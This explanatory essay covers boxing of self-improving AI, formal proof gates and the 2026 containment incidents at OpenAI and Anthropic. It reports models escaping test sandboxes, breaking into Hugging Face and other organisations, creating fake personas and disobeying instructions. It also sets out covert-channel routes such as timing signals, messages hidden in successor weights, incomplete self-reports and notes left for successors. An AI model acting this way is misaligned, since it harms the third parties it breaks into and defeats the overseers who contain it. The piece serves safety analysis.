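# Containing self-improving AI, and whether formal constraints could take the container's place

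## What containment, self-improvement and formal constraints are

Containment, or boxing, means limiting what passes between an AI system and the world, regardless of the system's goals. The container is the hardware, software and human procedures that enforce the limit. A channel is any route, intended or not, by which information or effects can cross the boundary. For example, a company might run a new model on machines with no internet connection and let staff see its output only through a filter. The model is then in a container with one known channel, though there may be others.

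Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which then do the same. The next system is the successor, whether it is a modified copy of the old one or a newly trained model. This complicates containment because engineers test a boundary against the system they have, and the process soon produces a different one. Containment is also harder because the contained system's output is another AI, which is made to be used.

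Some researchers therefore want the guarantee to come from constraints on the system and how it improves, rather than from the boundary around it. A formal constraint is a mathematically stated property that every action or successor must be proved to satisfy before it is accepted. A structural constraint is a limit that designers build into a system or its improvement process without a full proof, such as a cap on the computing power each generation may use.

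Suppose a small program controls the inlet valve of a water tank and can rewrite itself, and its owner wants only that the tank never overflow. To contain the program, the owner runs it on a computer whose only outgoing wire leads to the valve. The program then can't do harm elsewhere, but because its job requires control of the valve, it can still flood the floor unless the owner adds a float switch that cuts the inflow. A structural constraint might limit the program to one rewrite a week, which gives the owner time to look at each version but doesn't affect whether the version is any good. Under a formal constraint, the owner would install a rewrite only if it came with a proof that the water stays below the rim. Containment therefore limits the program's surroundings, the weekly limit slows the process, and the proof requirement restricts which rewrites the owner accepts.

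### From an idea of 1965 to a business plan

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued, without proposing a mechanism, that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) dates the idea back at least to Good's argument.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the attempts to supply one. It does not count programs like Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers player, which improved with feedback but used a learning rule that never changed. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, in the early 1980s, could edit its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on a human user who read the results and threw out the bad rules. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the survey's authors, worked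 on programs that could undo their own modifications when these failed to speed up long-term reward. His Gödel machine of 2003 would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite raised its expected utility.

Earlier self-improving systems had to search through enormous spaces of low-level code or raw numerical weights. Language models made the search far smaller, because they can propose changes in ordinary language and readable code. Ren and colleagues sort today's systems by whether they change the model's weights or the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Changes to the scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to undo. They can also produce a successor without any training, so inspecting only new models could miss it.

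By 2026 startups had formed around the idea, including one called Recursive. Conitzer also tried it as an ordinary user, asking an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. A single prompt was enough. When Conitzer then asked for improvements, the AI tried and evaluated a range of them, with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets, but the AI carried out the steps without help.

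### How much of the loop people still hold

Whether any of this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how much of the work people still do. AI may only speed up human researchers, who decide each step. It may do most of the steps while people approve them. Or it may design, train, test and deploy its successor without human approval. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, make nearly the same distinctions based on who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, a person who audits the results of an automatic test, or nobody.

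Conitzer encountered the ambiguity in October 2026, in a working group at an event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group's task was to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense, but its members soon realised they had to be clearer about what they meant by the phrase.

Conitzer worries that people will stop understanding what they approve and let self-improvement continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after opaque software has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman system's judgment about an even more capable successor.

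*When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes work at the company that falls somewhere between assistance and approval. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. On a standard exercise in speeding up a small model's training code, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In one safety research project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment. People could not review code fast enough, so AI now does some of the checking, with an automated Claude reviewer reading proposed changes before they merge.

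### Where things stood in late 2026

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

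The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the notice that opens METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

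None of this amounts to a closed loop. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although *Bot Mutiny* notes that researchers told METR of "signs of life". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In May, six months before METR published its results, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

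On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met one of the thresholds in its safety policy. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold requires as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two. Automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues. The policy applies when the company observes such a doubling or expects one. Anthropic relied on expectation, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than anything it had seen in current models.

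Researchers disagree about whether the doubling had already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, reads its findings as showing that the threshold had been crossed by early November (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

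Another statement in Anthropic's filings may matter more for containment. As Zinner points out, the company acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A developer that finds out late that its models have been improving faster will also find out late that its tests of the container are out of date. Better measurement would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

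### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better against a fixed external test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the test or the way it improves, so that nothing outside stays fixed. Nearly all of the papers study the bounded kind. As far as current evidence can measure, open-ended improvement is still limited, because it needs some outside signal of what is correct, models that train on their own output can degrade, and computing power runs short. Language models largely fail even at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, and trying to do so can make their answers worse.

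Chen and colleagues rank the available tests of self-improvement by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's evaluation of its own work. Researchers have demonstrated the largest gains with the strongest tests. EURISKO, whose human user weeded out bad rules, fit this pattern forty years earlier.

This evidence is incomplete, as Chen and colleagues admit, because the most advanced work goes on inside companies and outsiders see only what the companies publish. The published literature is almost entirely about bounded improvement, but some laboratories could have gone further.

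### What a proof needs

Open-ended improvement may change the test used to judge it. A formal constraint is an attempt to keep one test fixed while everything else changes. The water tank is a simple example of what this requires.

The owner first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not bring about. Here it could be that the water level never exceeds 90 cm. The owner also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment. In this example, the model could be that an open valve raises the level by at most 2 cm a minute and a shut valve lets nothing in. A new version of the program reads the level once a minute and opens the valve only when the level is 88 cm or below. A minute of inflow then takes the level to at most 90 cm. When the level is above 88 cm, the valve stays shut and the water does not rise. So if the level starts at or below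 90 cm, it never exceeds 90 cm.

A level of at most 90 cm is thus an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Two short checks have covered every minute there will ever be. The hope is to reason in the same way about successors. If the original system has the right property, and no successor gets in without a proof that it keeps the property, then the owner need not know how many successors will follow or how they work. (This assumes that the successors leave the entry procedure alone.)

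A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. The proof itself can come from a system that nobody trusts, even one much cleverer than its overseers, because the checker rejects any wrong step, no matter what produced it.

An update gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed successor. A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad update and complete if it never rejects a good one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. The difficulty is getting a useful degree of both. For example, a rewrite that opens the valve at 89 cm only when the water pressure is low and the inflow is slow may be safe. But the owner's world model doesn't include pressure, so no proof of its safety exists and the gate rejects the rewrite.

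The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the guarantee to hold. For the tank, it includes the level sensor, the computer, the proof checker, the world model and the specification. If the valve leaks when shut, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. The specification is also flawed, because a version that never opens the valve satisfies it but leaves the owner without water.

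### Could the proof replace the box?

Whether formal constraints could take the container's place for AI systems that build their successors may depend on the stage of development. During training, a model already takes actions in practice tasks, often using software tools, but its weights are still changing, so there is no finished successor to prove anything about. During internal use, the finished model works for its developer and helps build the next one. After release, it works for people the developer does not control, with little of the original container left.

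The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving AI needs a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form. There are four positions. Defenders of containment argue that a boundary can work even when nobody understands the system inside it, and they expect developers to strengthen the boundary as the system improves. Those who would replace containment with formal constraints answer that testing a container against one system is weak evidence that it will hold the next, whereas a proof covers every case within its assumptions. A third group wants both, using proofs to decide what may leave the container and keeping the container in case an assumption fails. A fourth group thinks no container or proof now available is good enough to justify starting the self-improvement loop.

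## The case for containment

The case for containment begins with how little anyone knows about the AI being contained. Developers who can't be sure of its goals need a safeguard that works whatever those goals are. A model with no route to the internet can't copy itself there, whether the attempt would have come from a hostile goal, a bug or a careless instruction.

Testing alone can't establish whether a system is safe. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out that a system that detects that it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested. A capable system may also try to take control of the test environment. Even a test of whether the system is safe to test may therefore be dangerous, so researchers need a test environment that stays secure whatever the result.

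Engineers can also build a container now, mostly from familiar security tools such as network controls and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). They can then attack it to see whether it holds, without needing a theory of how the model thinks.

A container limits the damage when something else goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) splits the risk of an AI agent into the chance of a failure and the damage that a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. If training halves the chance of a failure while new access makes each failure ten times as damaging, the expected damage is five times what it was, even though the model behaves better. Containment reduces the possible damage. For example, if a password never enters the container,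 neither a malicious user, nor an outside attacker, nor the model itself can get it out.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) agree with critics that containment is not a long-term solution to dangerous AI. They want to use it while developing AI that learns what people value and that helps its creators correct its faults, or at least doesn't resist correction. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first try.

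### From leaky programs to oracles

The problem of containing software is older than the worry about AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, about customers who run a program that someone else wrote. A customer might give a tax program private financial data and want it to return the result without passing the data to anyone else. The program could leak the data by saving it in a file that its author can read, or by hiding it in something it has a legitimate reason to send, such as the bill. It could also use what Lampson called a covert channel, one not designed to carry information. For example, by varying its load on the computer, the program could send a signal to anyone able to observe that load.

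Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. If it must call others, the customer has to trust them or confine them too. For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer, not the program, determines what goes into them. For example, a bill that is always for the same amount carries no information about the customer's income.

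*Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) considers an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In Lampson's problem, the tax customer was entitled to the answer and worried about everything else, but an oracle's answer may itself be dangerous, because a person reads it and acts on it. One precaution the paper discusses is resetting the oracle after each question so that it can't pursue a plan over many conversations. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

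In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy ranked levels of communication with a confined AI by how much information the AI and the outside world may exchange, so a developer can choose a level between free conversation and silence. He also proposed asking only safe questions, meaning questions that people could eventually answer without the AI's help. For example, a drug company with 5,000 candidate molecules could ask which ten to test first. It would have tested them all eventually, so the answer saves time without giving the company anything it does not understand.

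### What forty bits can carry

The strictest practical limit on output is a short list of multiple-choice answers. Suppose an operator puts twenty questions to an oracle and accepts only A, B, C or D in reply. Each answer has four possible values and so carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Twenty answers carry 40 bits, and the number of possible transcripts is

4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776,

or about 1.1 trillion. That is a large number of transcripts but a very short message. At the usual eight bits per character, 40 bits are enough for five typed letters.

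The AI therefore can't send out a copy of itself, a working program of any size or a paragraph of argument. This holds however intelligent the AI is, because the limit comes from the number of possible outputs. The operator can read all 80 options beforehand and remove any that would be dangerous to follow. But nobody can read all 1.1 trillion combinations, so a harm that arises only from several answers together could still get through.

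The count is correct only if the answers are the only channel. If the operator lets the AI decline to answer, each reply has five possible values and the total rises to about 46 bits. If the AI decides when to reply, the timing becomes a covert channel. With four options and sixteen delays that an observer can tell apart, each answer carries six bits instead of two, and the total triples to 120. The container can close this timing channel with Lampson's masking, by holding every answer back and releasing it at a fixed time.

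The limit also has to cover all the sessions together. A thousand sessions carry 40,000 bits, or 5,000 characters, which is about two pages of prose and more than enough for an argument. One reason to reset an oracle is that an AI that can't remember what it has already sent will struggle to spread a message across sessions.

None of this makes the answers true. A false one-bit answer about whether a bridge will hold can do harm if the operator believes it. The number of bits also doesn't fully measure the danger. Choosing ten molecules out of 5,000 takes about 101 bits, more than twice as many as the twenty answers, but it is arguably safer than asking about the bridge because the company tests the molecules before relying on them.

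The multiple-choice limit makes the AI much less useful. At 40 bits per session, getting out a short program of 3,000 characters would take 600 sessions, and getting out a small language model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take 400 million. A developer that wants its AI to build a successor could only leave the successor inside the container and ask questions about it. Babcock and colleagues consider the limit effective against an AI that would talk its way out, but they add that it would make the AI less useful and much harder to develop and study.

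### Talking the gatekeeper round

The classic objection to boxing is that a clever AI doesn't need to break the container if it can persuade somebody to open it. Babcock and colleagues recount role-play experiments in which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the AI, talked people playing the gatekeeper into letting him out although they had money at stake. They report that others later replicated the result. A few informal games can't establish how often this would happen with a real AI and trained staff. But the persuader was only human, so the games do give reason to doubt that a sensible person would simply refuse.

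The usual defense against manipulation is to limit what the gatekeeper hears. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues credit Yampolskiy with ways of restricting communication that would stop an AI of any intelligence from manipulating its operator into a dangerous act. That claim is too strong, because a single false answer about a bridge could lead to such an act. But strict limits do prevent the long conversations in which persuasion works best. The 2016 paper proposes tightening the limits as the AI gets more intelligent. Above some level, people would not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and above a higher level they would handle even its log files with great care.

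Limits like these don't suit an AI that works alongside people all day, and people may let it out of containment without any persuasion. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user's permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. The company then put the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it may change files in its own workspace but by default can't use the network. This cut the number of requests by 84%, so users have fewer chances to approve something carelessly.

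A designer can contain an agent without giving anyone the power to make exceptions. In the first version of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside it had the authority to expand what the agent could do. The user still chose which folder the agent could see, but while it worked, there was nobody it could persuade to loosen its limits.

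### What a container has to do

Disconnecting the computer from the internet is the first step, but most of the work remains. Babcock and colleagues list six requirements, three of which concern leaks. The container must block every unintended channel to the outside and keep simultaneous experiments from passing information to each other. Researchers must also be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, so that nothing one system leaves behind can affect the next.

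The other three concern evidence. The AI must have no control over the logs and debugging information that researchers use to study it. The container needs reliable tripwires, which are automatic checks that stop the run or alert the developers if the AI does something it shouldn't, and the AI must be unable to remove them or examine them closely. Researchers must also be able to repeat a run exactly, so that they can study odd behaviour. A computer with no connections could keep the AI inside but fail on all three, in which case researchers would learn nothing reliable about it.

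No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues believed engineers could build such software mostly from existing techniques. They sorted the possible measures by how burdensome they are. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the AI or its developers, and heavy containment, such as the multiple-choice limit, severely reduces performance, ease of development or usefulness. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were enough for the research of their day but unlikely to suffice for an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

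A convenient container that people use may protect more than a strict one that they work around. The 2017 guidelines warn of software that is secure only until it gets in a researcher's way and the researcher breaks something important to keep working.

### Layers and a limited number of uses

No single barrier is good enough. Babcock and colleagues checked the major products for virtual machines and sandboxing, and found that a critical flaw had been discovered in every one in the previous two years. They therefore recommend several dissimilar barriers, arranged so that the AI can attack an outer one only after breaking an inner one, with detectors in between to raise the alarm. If three barriers each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. The barriers have to differ because a faulty component shared by all three could raise that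 figure to nearly one in a hundred.

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than fifty safety measures and arranges them in four levels, modelled on the protection of a nuclear power station. Engineers choose a reactor design that tends to fail safely. Instruments monitor the chain reaction and shut it down if it speeds up. If that fails, a concrete shell holds the radiation in, and if the shell fails too, an exclusion zone around the plant keeps people at a distance. For AI, the first level is a safe design. The second limits the AI's capabilities and includes circuit breakers that trip if it tries to improve itself or turns against its owners. The third isolates it from the outside world, which is boxing in the narrow sense, and the fourth consists of measures to stop an AI that has escaped.

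Turchin considers the second level the most important, as in a reactor, where engineers put far more effort into preventing a runaway reaction than into surviving one. He thinks overseers can exploit the fact that a boxed AI has few ways to improve itself in secret, since it needs a method that it is clever enough to invent and that observers won't notice. Building a model of itself, for instance, would more than double its use of computing power, which is easy to see. Hiding its intentions is also difficult at first, because it must decide to hide them before it can do so, and a monitor that can read its reasoning may catch that decision.

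Turchin adds that safety need not be perfect if people use the system rarely. Suppose each use of an oracle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of 1,000 uses without a disaster is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For 10,000 uses, it falls to about 37%. He therefore suggests asking the oracle questions whose answers make further uses unnecessary, such as requesting, once, the code for a narrow program that can search for drugs by itself.

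This arithmetic assumes that the risk per use stays the same, which is doubtful if the system improves between uses. It also fits an oracle better than the agents of 2026, which take enormous numbers of actions. To have the same 90% chance over a billion actions, a developer would need a risk of about one in ten billion per action. Turchin expects that many independent measures would probably contain a human-level AI but might not contain a superintelligent one, and that confinement eventually fails. He sees a good box mainly as a way to prevent runaway self-improvement, so his account gives little support to letting that process run inside one.

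### How OpenAI contains models in training

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems, after which the company paused some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) recounts. The company then rebuilt much of its containment. Its reason for putting isolation first is the one that the boxing literature gave. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI holds that at the current state of research it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.)

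The most visible change is that frontier models, the most capable ones, no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell reported in October (*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). Models still have to learn to look things up, so they practise on a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). The copy has no live services behind it, so a model's requests can't change anything on a real website.

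Three barriers enforce this. A sandbox restricts what each job may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and controls at the edge of the network cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had designed the network controls so that a breach of one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, which reduces the risk that one fault defeats several barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers. Babcock and colleagues had suggested mock break-outs with human security researchers in the AI's position. With models in that role, OpenAI can now run such tests continually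 and at a scale that people could not match.

Monitoring supplements the barriers. In the system that OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of events. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerned a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stopped the model. In the later design, a job stops automatically in the most urgent case, when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

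Stopping a job is hard when thousands of processes are running on different machines. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop their program. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops too. The delay arises because machines temporarily store their permission to run instead of checking it constantly. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

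Thirty-five seconds is short for a single model, but 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each produced 100 tokens a second, they would produce 35 million tokens between the decision to halt and the halt itself. A fast halt limits how long an incident lasts, but it restricts output far less than a 40-bit limit does.

### What the container costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though the figure varies a great deal between jobs. It wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs involving its strongest models had to wait until engineers had moved them to the new environments. Babcock and colleagues would call this setup medium containment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,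 OpenAI also says that developers should document their safeguards before they continue a frontier training run, ideally in a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about risk.

Isolation causes problems in ordinary products too. When all of Claude Cowork ran inside its virtual machine, users couldn't use it at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved planning and conversation outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that they couldn't use their monitoring software to observe activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets them retrieve activity records after the fact, but acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring.

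Containment also puts a developer at a disadvantage when its rivals don't contain their models. Turchin calls boxing a local solution because it can't protect anyone from an AI whose makers, through neglect or malice, never boxed it.

These drawbacks help explain why models leave containment so early. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research from internal and external deployment, and limits sandboxing to research. Once a model passes a safety review, staff can use it outside the sandbox, with access to the internet and to the company's messages, source code and internal systems. By then the model is also helping to build its successor. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards leaving the sandbox as a major change in risk, and that from then on the company relies less on isolation and more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring.

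## Whether a container holds as its contents improve

A self-improvement loop changes the system inside a container after engineers have tested it. It also changes what comes out of the container, what has to go in and who does the checking, so a container that was strong at the start can fail later.

### How the loop strains the container

Engineers can test a container only against the people and models they have today. If the next model is better at finding flaws, it may find one that every earlier attacker missed. Tests of a model's behaviour have the same weakness. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that worked for long periods on open-ended problems, including mathematics that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In a limited internal rollout, the model behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI halted access, wrote new tests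 based on the incidents, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and brought the model back on a restricted basis. The persistence that helped with the mathematics had also given the model more chances to do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a test goes out of date in about half the time.

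The successor model that the loop produces also has to leave the container. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each carries 16 trillion bits, so the developer has to lift any forty-bit limit for the output it understands least. Inspection helps little, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading two terabytes of numbers. Even if the old model could choose only the last bit of one parameter in a million, it would control a million bits, enough for a hidden message of 125,000 characters. The successor would probably behave no differently in tests.

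Improvement needs computing power, data and feedback, all of which have to enter the container from outside. Data can come in on a one-way route, as with OpenAI's stored copy of the web, but a stored copy goes stale and doesn't include the results of new experiments. To get live feedback, the model has to send something out. A search query of 50 characters carries 400 bits, ten times as much as the 40-bit session. If a loop sent a million such queries a day, nobody could read them all. Some tests need a live connection too. Anthropic now wants evaluations of hacking ability to run without internet access by default, but it allows exceptions. In those cases, it works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

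AI also writes and tests parts of its own container. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to let the model under test try to escape before the real evaluation, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is sensible because no other attacker is as similar to the system the container must hold. But if the model finds ten gaps and reports nine, the engineers will close nine and believe the container is secure. A different model could check the report, but only if it is about as good at finding gaps.

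The last strain is on the people who review the work. Suppose a generation takes eight weeks to build and one week to review, so that review takes up a ninth of the cycle. If AI cuts the building time to one day, review takes up seven-eighths of the cycle, and a developer that dropped review could run the cycle eight times as fast.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a version of this problem that the company met in the spring of 2026. Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them. In these environments, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A person had to decide about every environment that the automatic checks flagged, and reviewers could not keep up with the flaws. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of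 them for problems. Review had slowed the loop, and in some cases it had also become a formality, because reviewers dismissed valid warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

### How the risk adds up over generations

Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of getting past the container. The chance that the container survives ten generations is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Now suppose that the first generation has only a 0.1% chance, but that the chance doubles with every successor. The chance of surviving all ten is

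0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968 × 0.936 × 0.872 × 0.744 × 0.488 ≈ 0.28,

or about 28%.

| Generations so far | Survival at a constant 1% | Survival if 0.1% doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 7 | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 27.8% |

The container whose risk grows is the safer of the two for the first five generations, so a developer judging it by its record would have no reason to worry. But the tenth generation alone has a 51% chance of escaping.

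These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the generations are independent. If they aren't, the real risk could be lower or higher. If the 1% is the chance that the container has one flaw that any model would find, then either all ten generations escape or none do, and the container has a 99% chance of holding. But if a model can leave its successor notes on how far it got, later generations are more likely to escape than the formula implies. The chance of escape also can't keep doubling, since it would reach 102% in the eleventh generation.

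### The break-outs and pauses of 2026

In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test had reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed. The evaluation continued despite a further alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July, made repairs and let the tests resume, but by 8 July the models had outside access again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune reports that the incident also affected four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

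Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible. It quarantined the weights of the model that had done most of the damage and delayed its frontier training runs. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, but called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. In the most serious case, the models reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic stopped all its evaluations of hacking ability on the day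 it found the first signs, and later tried to tell the organisations. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported further cases. During its tests of models from both firms, agents had created fake online personas and improperly approached real people and companies (Harvard Gazette, *When AI goes rogue*, 2026). The Claude model involved had internet access by design, so it disobeyed its instructions but did not escape a container. The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that Google has had such incidents too.

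On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune describes this as the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI did so because of the July break-out and because of evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

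A month later, on 20 September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a closed training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). It abandoned the training of the model involved and planned a fresh run. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

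A 1% risk per generation looks optimistic against this record. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The chance per run would have to be 600 times lower, about one in 14 million, for that many runs to carry a combined risk of 1%. The comparison is rough, because these were hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, and four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise. But a single generation of models goes through so many runs that even a tiny risk in each one adds up.

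### Bad configuration or stronger models?

Anthropic's incidents look like mistakes in setting up the tests. A misunderstanding with an outside partner left the internet connection open, while the instructions told the models they had none. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it later admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. Outsiders found similar faults at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, likewise points to gaps in monitoring and governance. If these accounts are right, developers can learn from each failure, and the risk per generation should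 fall.

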